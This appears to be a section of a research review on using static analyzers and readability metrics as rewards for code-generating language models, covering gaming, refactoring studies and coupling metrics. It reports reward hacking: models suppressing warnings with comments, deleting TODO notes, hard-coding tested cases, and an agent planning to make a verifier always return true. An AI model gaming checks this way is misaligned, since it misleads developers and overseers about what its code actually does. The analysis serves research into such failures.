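| Version of `shipping_fee` | r_quality | r_function | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
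| Always returns `None`, and its signature declares this | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Original without type annotations | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Original with type annotations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original with every type declared as `Any` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic version with type annotations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup table of the tested orders, wrong for all others | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MyPy accepts whatever the code does with a value annotated `Any`, so these annotations pass the check without giving the reader any information. The original also gets the same reward as the arithmetic version, which is harder to change, and as a lookup table that works only for the tested orders.

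Because the reward adds the two parts together, a program that passes 80 percent of the tests but has one type error earns 0.4, less than the version that always returns `None`. In a later experiment, Kadam used a stricter reward that required programs to pass the tests and have no findings, so a program that does nothing earned no credit.

### Ten techniques with the same number of calls

Comparing a loop's result with the model's first draft exaggerates the benefit of the feedback. A loop with three rounds calls the model four times, and the best of four independent drafts also tends to be better than a single draft. Kadam's October 2026 re-evaluation therefore gave every technique the same number of calls per task.

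The main experiment used Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 and 26 billion parameters. The reference method, best-of-n sampling, discarded versions that failed the tests visible to the model, then kept the one with the lowest weighted count of findings from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, which checks for insecure dependencies. The analyzer loop, which followed the design by Blyth and colleagues, returned at most three findings per round and kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and reduced the findings.

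Kadam then used SonarQube to count maintainability issues and calculate cognitive complexity in each program, and Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge to score readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with a correction for length. On Claude's own code, the loop reduced issues per thousand lines from 21.37 in a single answer to 7.81. Average cognitive complexity per function barely changed, from 7.68 to 7.75. The judge's score rose from 4.30 to 4.53, but code from best-of-four sampling scored 4.73.

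The other models showed the same pattern. Each cell gives the result for the loop first and for best-of-four sampling second.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.81 / 15.32 | 7.75 / 7.26 | 4.53 / 4.73 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.31 / 21.82 | 9.79 / 10.40 | 3.75 / 3.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.19 / 19.23 | 9.01 / 8.86 | 3.94 / 4.48 |
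| Gemma 4 26B | 10.80 / 20.65 | 9.44 / 9.91 | 3.84 / 4.27 |

The loop left about half as many issues as sampling on every model, but the judge preferred the sampled code every time. Claude judged its own code in the first row, which could bias the score. GPT-6.1 Sol, a judge from another company, also rated the loop's code reliably lower on three of the four models and higher on none.

The judge's score rose much less per issue removed in the loop than in sampling. On Claude's code, sampling removed 6.05 issues per thousand lines and raised the score by 0.43 points. The loop removed 13.56 issues per thousand lines and raised it by 0.23, about a quarter as much per issue. The ratio was similar for gpt-oss-120b and lower for the larger Gemma. For the smaller Gemma, the loop's code scored below a single answer.

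This difference fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The loop edits a finished program to remove the flagged problems and can leave the rest unchanged.

The next table shows all the techniques on Gemma 4 31B, where Kadam could also change the model's weights. Every technique except the single answer used four calls. The last column gives the average human rating on a five-point scale, compared with best-of-four sampling and pooled over all the models tested.

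| Technique | Issues per 1,000 lines | Judge's score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 26.52 | 3.74 | |
| Instruction to write good code | 24.73 | 4.03 | −0.19 |
| Plan before coding | 23.56 | 4.03 | −0.08 |
| Analyzer loop | 10.19 | 3.94 | −0.14 |
| Model criticizes its own code | 24.59 | 4.21 | −0.16 |
| Separate reviewer model | 23.08 | 4.16 | −0.04 |
| Retrieved style guides and examples | 20.10 | 4.16 | −0.06 |
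| Best-of-four sampling | 19.23 | 4.48 | 0 |
| Training on clean solutions | 16.73 | 4.54 | +0.05 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse solutions | 15.08 | 4.51 | +0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning with tests and analyzers | 12.93 | 4.51 | +0.07 |

The instruction, planning and retrieval rows and the three rows with training also include best-of-four sampling. With a single call, the instruction to write good code added 4 to 7 issues per thousand lines, so the gains in its row come from the sampling.

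Reinforcement learning on tests and analyzer findings removed a third of the issues that sampling left, and the judge's score stayed about the same. The trained model writes the whole program from scratch instead of patching a finished one. However, no trained model produced clearly more readable code than the untrained model did with four samples.

Human ratings showed no reliable difference between any of the techniques. Kadam rated 440 programs without knowing which technique had produced them, and a second engineer rated 383 of them. Every technique's average was within 0.19 points of best-of-four sampling's, and the margin of error was about 0.26. If the programs were spread evenly, each technique had only about 50. The loop's 0.14-point deficit was in the same direction as the judge's preference, but it is too small to confirm that preference, and the sample is too small to rule it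 out. The raters also agreed only moderately, and both worked at the same company.

The loop's effect on correctness depended on the benchmark. On HumanEval+, a set of short problems that the models have probably seen in training, the loop lowered the pass rate by 5 to 10 percentage points for three models and raised it by 4 points for gpt-oss-120b, compared with a single attempt. On programming contests held after July 1, 2026, which none of the models could have seen, no technique made a reliable difference. With the loop, Claude solved 66 percent of larger tasks from real projects, compared with 75 percent in a single attempt.

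Kadam repeated the comparison on nine more models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and the loop again left roughly half as many issues as sampling. The design may have biased the comparison. The loop often stopped early, so it probably used fewer calls than sampling. The quality scores also included programs that failed their tests, so a short, broken program could look maintainable.

### Fixes that pass the analyzer but not a reviewer

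Lowering issue counts without making the code clearer is a mild failure, since the code still works and may read slightly better. The review part of *Beyond Passing Tests* also covers cases where the analyzer approved code that people would reject.

The most extreme case comes from *From Metrics to Improvement*, in which Islam, Soveizi and colleagues gave models feedback from Pylint, Radon and Bandit for up to five rounds without running tests. According to Kadam, effectively empty output got a Maintainability Index of 100 and no code smells (signs of poor design). Radon gives an empty file the top score because the index uses the logarithms of the code's volume and length, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

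Wadhwa and colleagues had a model revise code until CodeQL, a security and quality analyzer, stopped reporting the problem. Reviewers rejected 55 percent of the revisions that passed. When a second model ranked the candidate fixes before review, the rejection rate fell to 48 percent. A rejected fix does not necessarily game the check, because reviewers also reject ordinary mistakes.

Joos and colleagues built an agent that fixes SonarQube warnings in Java projects and must keep the build and tests working. Its fixes were plausible in 96.8 percent of cases, but manual inspection found a correct fix in 86.3 percent. The gap is much smaller than in the CodeQL study, which the build and test checks may partly explain.

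An analyzer doesn't detect the removal of code it has no rule about. When Chen, Bian and colleagues had models revise code repeatedly, adding a static-analysis gate raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5 to 20.8 percent, because the rules did not detect when a revision removed a protective check. A readability metric doesn't detect such removals either. If `shipping_fee` began by rejecting negative weights, deleting that check would lower its complexity, and the tests would still pass unless one of them used a negative weight.

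Tests help, but a model can game them as well. GPT-5, an older model, cheated in 76 percent of tasks on a benchmark designed to catch programs that recognize the test inputs. An agent in a training run planned to make a verification function always return true. If a reward depends on tests and an analyzer, a program that solves only the test cases can satisfy both, and people will then have to maintain it.

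### Suppression comments and changed settings

Models can also silence a warning without changing the code. Bandit skips a line with the comment `# nosec`, comments that start with `# pylint: disable` turn off Pylint checks, and MyPy ignores errors on a line marked `# type: ignore`. In the loop by Blyth and colleagues, silencing a serious Bandit finding with a comment would improve a program's fitness by 30, and the tests would still pass. In REAL, a few such comments could raise r_quality from 0 to 1. Neither method's description includes a step that removes these comments before scoring.

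No published rate seems to exist for how often models do this under pressure. Kadam's summary of documented cases includes rejected fixes, deleted code, cached timing results and removed defences, but no suppression comments. The closest measurement is Wynter's count of deleted features, but the agents in that study had no score to improve.

Models can edit lint settings mainly when they work as agents in a whole repository. In the experiments by Blyth and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, the model returned only a program, so it could not raise a threshold or exclude a file in the project's configuration. These results may therefore understate how much an agent with access to those files would game the metric.

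A researcher could easily measure the rate by running the analyzer on the final code, then removing all suppression comments, restoring the original settings and running it again. The increase in findings is the number of issues the model hid. Someone would still have to inspect them, because some suppressions are correct.

The SQL example shows why banning all suppressions could backfire. A safe version of the function would check the table's name against the list of tables in the database and then insert it into the query as text. Bandit would still flag the line because it looks for queries assembled from strings. The right response is to keep the code and suppress the warning. A loop that forbids suppressions would push the model toward the version with the placeholder, which raises no warning but never works.

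### Where quality feedback has helped

The strongest evidence for a quality reward comes from Robeyns, who trained a model with a library of code-quality measures. In a blind comparison, expert annotators confirmed the improvement that the measures showed. This is better evidence about readability than an issue count because the annotators did not use the rules that the model had learned to satisfy.

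The result is compatible with the matched-budget comparison, because Kadam asked whether a technique beats four samples from the same model, which is harder than beating a single answer. Against a single answer, the judge preferred the analyzer loop's code for three of four models and the code from every trained model. A combination of many measures may also be harder to satisfy with superficial edits than one analyzer's warnings, although neither experiment tested this directly.

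Leaving static analysis out of training can also make code less secure. When Yao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on tests alone, the share of its database programs without a detected security flaw fell from 88 to 6 percent. With both tests and static analysis as rewards, it rose to 100 percent, and the share that passed the tests was almost the same. Training on tests alone rewards correct answers, so it gives the model no incentive to keep protections that the tests don't check.

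Feedback on complexity can also slow its growth in code that an agent changes. Feedback from Wily, a tool that tracks the complexity of Python projects over time, reduced this growth by 10 to 27 percent in a test on 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects. The test did not measure clarity, and an agent could get the same reduction by moving conditions out of the counted code.

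## Refactoring by language models: metric changes against judged clarity

A refactored program does the same job as the original, so comparing the two versions is a useful test of readability metrics. The comparison requires a judgment of which version is clearer, and studies of model refactoring differ widely in how they make it. Some rely on the metrics themselves, some use a readability model, and others ask people which version they prefer. Very few test whether people understand the refactored code.

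### Metrics as the only judge

Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, studied changes that coding agents described as readability improvements. They searched about 1.38 million agent commits (saved sets of changes) for words such as "readability", "clarity" and "easier to read", which appeared in 0.3 percent of the commit messages. They ran Radon on the code before and after 403 of these commits, all of which changed Python files.

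| Metric | Commits that made it worse | Median change | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability Index | 56.1% | −0.12 | −3.25 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 42.7% | 0 | +3.13 |
| Lines of code | 71.5% | +6 | +27.61 |

Only 9.7 percent of the commits lowered cyclomatic complexity. The agents stated the goal but the scores got worse, which is the reverse of metric gaming. It is unclear from the data whether the code or the metrics were at fault.

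The metrics could easily be misleading. Splitting `shipping_fee` into well-named functions lowers its index score from 58 to 55, mainly because the code gets longer, although a colleague looking for the member discount has less to read. Two of the authors and a third inspector classified 231 of the commits by purpose, and 42.4 percent dealt with complex or long logic. If the agents often handled such logic by extracting functions, the summed complexity would rise even where the code became clearer.

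The median decline was also small. Adding three source lines to a 100-line file lowers the index by about 0.28 points, more than twice that decline. The much larger mean changes come from a minority of big commits, some of which probably included unrelated changes. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

Some of the commits clearly helped. One replaced hand-written string escaping, with nested formatting and exception handling, with a single call to Python's `json.dumps`. But the inspectors were sorting commits by purpose, and nobody compared the code before and after each commit for clarity. Horikawa and colleagues still suggest agents that reject refactorings when code size or Halstead complexity grows. That rule would have blocked the split of `shipping_fee` into well-named parts.

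Better metrics don't establish that refactored code is clearer. *Code Refactoring with LLM* (2025) reports that, across five programming languages, refactoring cut the average program from 18–21 lines to about 7–10, and the average complexity of the Python programs fell from 5.00 to 2.28. A program can shrink because the model removed clutter, packed the logic into dense expressions or dropped part of it. Almost all the original programs compiled, but even in Java, the most reliable language after refactoring, about 5 percent of the new versions did not.

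### Repeated requests for readability

Agents in real projects usually refactor code once. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, asked GPT-5.1 to refactor the same code for readability five times in a row. They took 230 Java files from a teaching collection of algorithms, chosen because its code already follows good practice. They also made two damaged versions of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments. Each request started without any history from earlier rounds.

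The table shows the percentage of lines that stayed the same in each round.

| Round | Original file | Meaningless names and comments | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 31 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 65 | 71 |
| 3 | 86 | 80 | 82 |
| 4 | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| 5 | 92 | 90 | 89 |

The model did most of the restructuring in the first round, when it renamed variables, moved code into new methods and deleted comments. Over five rounds, the average file grew from about 3 methods to 6 and from fewer than 60 lines of code to about 73, while comments inside the code almost disappeared. From the third round on, at least 80 percent of lines stayed the same, although the model kept making small edits.

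Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model has an internal idea of what readable code looks like. But the fact that its output stops changing under repeated refactoring is, alone, weak evidence that people would share this idea, because an automatic formatter also leaves its own output unchanged the second time, whether or not anyone likes the style. The model also rewrote more than half the lines of files that needed little improvement.

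The starting version affected the text of the result but had little effect on its structure. After five rounds, all three versions had about the same number of methods and lines of code. However, the similarity between the original and the version without comments fell from 0.98 out of 1 to about 0.87. Removing the comments had not changed the program, yet the model refactored the two copies differently. The versions with meaningless names started at a similarity of 0.85 and also ended near 0.87. The files therefore came to share a common style without converging on one best version.

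The wording of the request mattered more. When the prompt emphasized names, the model renamed something on an average of 20.5 percent of the original files' lines per round, compared with 4.9 percent under the general prompt. It sometimes changed a name and later changed it back, so a loop that stops only when the model proposes no more changes might run for a long time, and reviewers would have to read every round of renaming.

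The researchers ran the available unit tests for 154 of the files, and the pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round of refactoring. Most failures were in edge cases such as empty input.

Peitek and colleagues did not measure whether the code became more readable, and they warn that deleting comments can erase the reasons behind a design. Developers sometimes put such information back. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026) compares 190 suggestions from ChatGPT with the code that developers committed. Common changes included adding or extending documentation and removing unused code from the suggestion.

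### A readability model as the judge

Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026), in *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, scored refactored code with the readability model from Scalabrino's group. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 100 Python classes and a list of standard refactorings to apply where suitable, and repeated the process ten times for each class. GPT-4o mini's reports of its changes listed 950 uses of Extract Method and only 5 variable renamings.

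Style warnings from Flake8, a Python linter, became less common, and cognitive complexity fell slightly. The number of statements hardly changed, and neither did the number of code smells reported by SonarCloud, the online version of SonarQube. But the average readability score fell from 0.620 to 0.596, and it was lower in 70.7 percent of the classes.

This decline is statistically significant, because Midolo and colleagues' 95 percent confidence interval for the average change, −0.038 to −0.010, excludes zero. They call it insignificant, but they tested only whether refactoring had raised the score. The decline is small, about a quarter of the standard deviation among the original classes.

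Their main example is a class for arithmetic with complex numbers. The following sketch shows the pattern for multiplication. The original style names each intermediate result:

```python
def multiply(a, b):
    real = a.real * b.real - a.imag * b.imag
    imaginary = a.real * b.imag + a.imag * b.real
    return complex(real, imaginary)
```

The refactored style passes the formula to a helper that all the operations share:

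```python
def multiply(a, b):
    return _calculate(a, b, lambda r1, i1, r2, i2:
                      (r1*r2 - i1*i2, r1*i2 + i1*r2))

def _calculate(a, b, operation):
    return complex(*operation(a.real, a.imag, b.real, b.imag))
```

The helper removes some repetition, but a reader has to match four arguments to four parameters and remember that the first result is the real part. Neither version contains a branch, so their complexity scores barely differ.

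In this case the readability model's scores probably match most readers' judgments. But the scores have only weak to moderate agreement with human ratings, so lower scores in 70.7 percent of classes are a reason to ask people whether the code became less readable, which the researchers did not do.

Some refactorings also looked cleaner because they left out some of the original behavior. On average, 84 percent of the classes passed all their tests after refactoring. One that failed was a hotel system whose check-in function originally handled three cases: a guest asks for more rooms than booked, exactly the number booked, or fewer. The model moved the logic into four well-named helpers and kept only two cases, "equal" and "not equal". If a guest who had booked two rooms asked for three, the refactored code would record a booking for minus one room, whereas the original returned `False` and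 left the booking unchanged.

### People comparing two versions

Nunes, Nadi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects*, evaluated fixes with an analyzer, a build and human readers. They chose 127 issues that SonarQube had reported in ten open-source Java projects, such as functions with high cognitive complexity, nested conditional expressions and leftover "TODO" notes. GitHub's Copilot Chat and Meta's Llama 3.1 tried to fix them, Llama once with only an instruction and once with three examples of similar fixes. The researchers counted a fix as clean if the project compiled, the tests passed, the issue disappeared and no new one appeared.

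Forty-five computer science students acted as project maintainers. They compared 51 clean fixes with the original methods, in random order, and said which version was more readable. At least two students judged each pair.

| Setup | Clean fixes (of 127) | Did not compile | Failed tests | Pairs where most students preferred the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | 41 | 32 | 9 | 14 of 16 |
| Llama, instruction only | 38 | 42 | 19 | 12 of 17 |
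| Llama, with examples | 57 | 37 | 18 | 9 of 18 |

The fix won 35 of the 51 pairs, the original won 7, and the other 9 were tied or rated equivalent. The abstract reports the fix's share as 68.63 percent of participants, but that figure is the percentage of pairs. Of the 153 individual ratings, 59 percent favored the fix and 29 percent the original. This is good evidence that removing an analyzer warning can make code more readable.

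The setup with the most clean fixes did worst with readers. Multiplying the two success rates suggests that roughly 28 percent of issues ended in a fix that readers preferred with Copilot Chat, compared with 22 percent for Llama with examples and 21 percent for Llama without them. By this estimate, the advantage that the examples gave Llama on SonarQube's count almost disappears.

Part of the reason is that the examples showed Llama it could satisfy SonarQube's rule for tracking "TODO" comments by deleting them. With the examples, Llama cleanly fixed 12 of the 16 TODO issues, compared with 2 without them. Deleting a comment removes the warning but leaves the work undone and the next developer unaware of it. Across all setups, students preferred the original in three of the six TODO pairs and the fix in one.

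A related rule flags commented-out code. In one project it flagged a comment explaining how the program extends a formula from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, apparently because the mathematical notation looked like code. Deleting that comment would satisfy the rule but remove the explanation.

Students liked the fixes for high cognitive complexity much better, preferring all six that they saw. But the two models had cleanly fixed only 10 of the 26 such functions between them, and students never saw the failures. A model that refactors only easy functions will look better in a comparison like this than one that attempts the hard ones. Both models are also well behind current ones, which can usually run the build and correct compilation errors.

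Chand, Kilic and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether better metric scores accompany better ratings when several models refactor the same code. They asked five small models to extract methods from 840 Python contest solutions. Nine developers with four to eight years of experience then rated solutions to five problems, each in its original form and as refactored by three of the models. The last two columns of the table below use a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree).

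| Version | Highest complexity | Lines per method | Passed all tests | "I can easily understand" | "I would accept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.60 | 12.1 | | −0.13 | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.29 | 5.6 | 81% | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 3.45 | 6.2 | 83% | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 3.67 | 7.3 | 64% | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Both the metrics and the developers' judgments favor every refactored version over the original, but they rank the models differently. CodeQwen1.5 scores worst on all three metrics, yet developers found its code easier to understand than DeepSeek-Coder's and were more willing to accept it. A metric may therefore help detect that a long function needs splitting without measuring how well a model split it. With three models and five problems, the reversal could be due to chance. The developers also agreed only modestly with one another, at 0.30 on a scale where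 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The comparison with the original was probably not blind. The survey included the acceptance question only for the refactored versions, so developers could tell which version was which, and some may have expected the refactored code to be better.

Complexity scores need to be paired with a correctness check. Code from Llama 3.2, the smallest model in the experiment, had the lowest complexity, 2.87, but passed all the tests on only about a third of the programs. Chand and colleagues attribute low complexity scores like this to incomplete or oversimplified code.

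### People answering questions about refactored code

Having people answer questions about the code is a stronger test than asking for ratings. Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis (2025), in *GazeCopilot*, did this with 25 developers. Each developer read three deliberately messy snippets while an eye tracker recorded four signs of difficulty, such as long pauses on one spot and widening pupils. The developer then had Copilot improve each snippet in a different way:

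- with a prompt that the developer wrote;
- with a fixed prompt describing a reader who showed all four signs of difficulty;
- with a prompt describing only the signs that this developer had shown.

Both automatic prompts ended with "Improve the code." Developers understood code refactored with the third method more accurately than code refactored with the other two. They also understood it faster than code from their own prompts and rated it more readable.

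Elfares and colleagues attribute this to their tool refactoring only the aspects of the code that the developer found difficult. There is reason to doubt this, because the eye-tracking measures are averages over the whole reading session and the prompts do not mention particular lines, so Copilot had no information about where the developer had struggled. It may instead have changed less because the description contained fewer signs of difficulty.

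Changing less could itself help, because the developers had already read the messy version. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 people searched for planted faults in newly written code. They took about 2 minutes on code they had written themselves, 2.5 minutes on code they had produced with a language model and just over 4 minutes on code they had never seen. When a model rewrites more than half of a file, as GPT-5.1 did in its first round of refactoring, the file's author probably loses some of the advantage of knowing the code.

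The eye-tracking experiment compares ways of refactoring with one another. It does not show that refactored code is easier to understand than the original, because no participants answered questions about the original snippets as a control.

*Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers* (Saha, Al Hasan et al., 2026) comes closest to testing a readability metric as a target. Its prompt tells a model to count points for branches, loops and nesting and to keep each function at seven points or fewer, a limit based on Miller's law that people can keep about seven items in mind. In a study with 20 first-semester students, reported ability to identify what functions do rose by 31.3 percent, and reported structural readability rose by 22 percent.

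The students' own reports are closer to the ratings in the other studies than to a test of understanding. The prompt also asked for better names, less duplication and a sequential order, any of which could explain the gains. Compared with a plain request for readable code, the prompt reduced refactoring failures by 54 to 71 percent, partly because it told the model not to alter exact strings and numbers. A point limit may therefore be safe as one instruction among several, but this experiment cannot show that the limit itself helps readers.

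### How often people judge the result

The table brings together the seven studies that describe the refactored code in most detail.

| Study | What the model aimed for | What the metrics showed | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horikawa and colleagues | Readability, by the agents' own description | Index fell in 56.1% of commits, complexity rose in 42.7% | Nobody compared versions |
| Midolo and colleagues | A list of standard refactorings | Fewer style warnings; readability model's score fell in 70.7% of classes | Nobody compared versions |
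| Peitek and colleagues | Readability, five times in a row | Twice as many methods; few changes after round two | Informal checks by the authors only |
| Nunes and colleagues | Removing SonarQube issues | 30 to 45% of issues fixed cleanly | Students preferred the fix in 35 of 51 pairs |
| Chand and colleagues | Extracting methods | Highest complexity fell from 4.60 to between 3.29 and 3.67 | Developers rated all refactored versions above the original |
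| Elfares and colleagues | Readability for one particular reader | Not the subject of the study | Developers understood code from the personalized prompt best |
| Saha and colleagues | At most seven complexity points per function | Complexity rose less often than with a plain prompt | Students reported better understanding |

Four of the seven studies include human readers, but the practice is less common than that suggests. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 peer-reviewed studies and found that 13 (26 percent) had used human feedback, with 3 to 60 participants each. Eight asked professionals, four asked only students, and one asked both professors and students. The feedback can also be little more than an opinion about a tool. In one of the 13, 68 percent of the engineers preferred the study's own refactoring tool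 to its competitors.

Readability gets limited attention in research on new code too. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) reviews 109 studies on qualities other than correctness. Readability accounts for 12.9 percent of the studies and security for 33.6 percent. Practitioners in the paper's two industry workshops prioritized maintainability and readability.

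Human readers mostly judged the refactorings favorably, but the original code had obvious room for improvement. Nunes and colleagues started from methods that SonarQube had flagged, Chand and colleagues from contest solutions that developers rated slightly below neutral, and Elfares and colleagues from snippets that were messy on purpose. The models also made substantial changes to code that was already good, in the teaching collection and the benchmark's reference classes, but no independent reader assessed those changes. A team that runs a refactoring agent over a whole project is most likely to harm the code that was already good.

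None of the seven studies measured how well people could change the refactored code. Chand and colleagues came closest by asking developers whether they would feel comfortable adding features to it.

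## Coupling, cohesion and dependency metrics as harder targets

Renaming variables and extracting methods usually change code within one file, and most metrics in refactoring studies score one function, class or file at a time. Dependency metrics measure which parts of a program use which others. They may be harder to game because a generator can change how a function looks without changing those dependencies.

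### What the metrics count

Coupling is the degree to which modules depend on one another. A module can be a file, a class or a package, depending on the tool. A simple coupling measure counts how many other classes each class uses. When coupling is low, a developer can change one module without reading many others. Cohesion is the degree to which the contents of one module belong together.

Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) scores a class by the fields, or stored values, that its methods share. The original version compares every pair of methods:

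LCOM = P − Q, or 0 if Q is larger than P

P is the number of pairs with no field in common, and Q is the number that share at least one. A lower score is better.

Propagation cost is the share of module pairs in a whole program that are linked directly or through other modules. If module A imports B and B imports C, a change to C can affect A, so A and C count as linked. The measure counts each direction as a separate pair and each module as linked to itself, so n modules have n² pairs.

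Suppose `shipping_fee` is in a module that imports another module, `tariffs`. Splitting the function into helpers in the same module, replacing its branches with arithmetic, or adding docstrings leaves the import in place, so propagation cost doesn't change. But better names don't change it either, so the version of `shipping_fee` with descriptive function names gets the same score as the one with numbered steps.

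### Four modules and an event bus

Suppose an online shop has four modules in a chain: `checkout` imports `shipping`, which imports `tariffs`, which imports `currency`. If each module counts as reaching itself, `checkout` reaches four modules, `shipping` three, `tariffs` two and `currency` one. That makes 10 linked pairs out of 16, a propagation cost of 62.5 percent.

A generator could replace the imports with an event bus, a module that receives messages and passes each one to the functions that have signed up for it. Each of the four modules then imports only the bus, so it reaches itself and the bus, while the bus reaches only itself. That gives 9 linked pairs out of 25, so the propagation cost falls to 36 percent.

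But `checkout` still can't show a price unless `shipping`, `tariffs` and `currency` all work. If a developer renames a field in the message that `tariffs` sends, `shipping` breaks as it would have before. The reader also has to search for the code that handles each message.

The apparent gain grows with the size of the program. For a chain of n modules, the propagation cost is (n + 1) / (2n), and with a bus it is (2n + 1) / (n + 1)². With 20 modules, the bus would lower it from 52.5 to 9.3 percent.

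There are easier ways to change the score. The table compares several designs of the same program.

| Design | Modules | Direct links | Linked pairs of different modules | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 3 | 6 | 62.5% |
| Chain plus four empty modules | 8 | 3 | 6 | 21.9% |
| Everything in one module | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Event bus, counting imports | 5 | 4 | 4 | 36% |
| Event bus, counting calls at run time | 5 | 7 | 16 | 84% |

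Adding four empty modules lowers propagation cost more than the bus does, because the empty modules increase the number of possible pairs. A team can prevent this by counting linked pairs instead of dividing them by the number of possible pairs, but then merging all the code into one module gives a perfect score of 0.

The last row adds the bus's calls to the three modules that receive messages. This exposes the hidden dependencies but also overstates them, because a call graph that ignores message content connects every sender to every receiver. A tool would also have to run the program to record these calls, and it would miss any that the tests don't trigger.

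An event bus can be the better design if the sender doesn't need an answer. For example, when a customer places an order, the warehouse and the email system can both react without `checkout` referring to either. The caller of a price calculation does need an answer, so using the bus there has little benefit beyond a lower coupling score.

### A logger that makes a class look cohesive

The following class does two unrelated jobs:

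```python
class ShippingDesk:
    def __init__(self, rates, addresses):
        self.rates = rates
        self.addresses = addresses

    def quote(self, parcel):
        return self.rates[parcel.country] * parcel.weight

    def raise_rate(self, country, amount):
        self.rates[country] += amount

    def save_address(self, customer, address):
        self.addresses[customer] = address

    def print_label(self, customer):
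        print(self.addresses[customer])
```

Excluding the constructor, the class has four methods, which form six pairs. Two pairs share a field and four don't, so LCOM is 4 − 2 = 2. If every method also writes a message to `self.logger`, all six pairs share a field and LCOM falls to 0, the best score, even though the class still does two unrelated jobs.

If only `quote` and `save_address` use the logger, with one log message each, three pairs of methods share a field and three don't, so LCOM is again 0. A rule that ignored fields used by every method would therefore not prevent this.

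Researchers have proposed many other cohesion formulas, partly because the original LCOM drew so much criticism. *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues, 2012) gives the formulas for five. LCOM5 depends on the proportion of methods that use each field. The other four, Tight Class Cohesion (TCC), Class Cohesion (CC), Sensitive Class Cohesion (SCOM) and Low-level Similarity-based Class Cohesion (LSCC), compare the fields that methods have in common. The table applies all five to the shipping class with a logger in every method, and to a genuine repair that splits the original class into one for rates and one for addresses.

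| Metric | Best score | Original | With logger | Each class after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCOM (pairs) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| LCOM5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0 |
| TCC | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| CC | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1 |
| SCOM | 1 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 1 |
| LSCC | 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 1 |

Adding a logger that every method uses improves all six scores. LCOM and TCC score this the same as splitting the class, because they depend only on whether two methods share any field. The other four improve less than they would from a split, so a generator that kept optimizing them could still raise its scores by splitting the class. Many well-designed classes also log in every method, so a logger is not evidence of gaming.

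### Search programs that optimized structure

Programs were optimizing these metrics long before language models could write code. In search-based refactoring, a program tries many small changes that preserve behaviour, such as moving a class or a method, and keeps those that improve a score. This is a useful test of the metrics because the search has no information about good design beyond the score.

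Schröder, van der Feltz and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Software Re-Modularization*, tried this at the payment company Adyen, whose main codebase had more than 5.5 million lines in hundreds of modules. Their program looked for classes to move from one module to another. It had four objectives:

- few dependencies between modules;
- high cohesion, measured as the number of dependencies inside a module divided by the largest number possible;
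- a low cost of rebuilding the software after changes;
- few moves.

The program used a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates sets of moves and keeps the best trade-offs. It discarded any result in which two modules depended on each other, because the software could not be built that way. The table shows how much the best solutions improved each measure.

| Solution | Cohesion | Coupling | Rebuild cost | Classes moved |
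|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objectives, best for cohesion | 205.1% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 170 |
| All objectives, best for coupling | 151.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 138 |
| Cohesion alone | 530.4% | 1.2% | not given | 418 |
| Coupling alone | 322.3% | 6.0% | −8.1% | 244 |
| Rebuild cost alone | 55.0% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 67 |

Cohesion rose greatly because the search created many modules with only a few classes. A module of ten classes with 15 dependencies among them has 15 of 90 possible links, a cohesion of 17 percent. If two of those classes, one of which uses the other, move to their own module, it has 1 of 2 possible links, or 50 percent. Cohesion was still rising after 72 hours, and Schröder and colleagues suspected that the search was heading for one class per module, which no developer would accept.

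Coupling was much harder to improve. Even when it was the only objective, the search reduced it by 6 percent, and rebuild cost worsened by 8.1 percent. The gain was small partly because the search started from sets of at most 100 moves in a codebase with thousands of classes. Merging all the modules would have reduced coupling to zero, but that would have taken far more moves.

The researchers had also tried two other cohesion measures, based on which classes change together and which are used together. They dropped both because the third improved more in early tests. This is a risky way to choose a target, since a metric that improves quickly under optimization may be easy to game. They later concluded that the metric they kept did not represent cohesion accurately.

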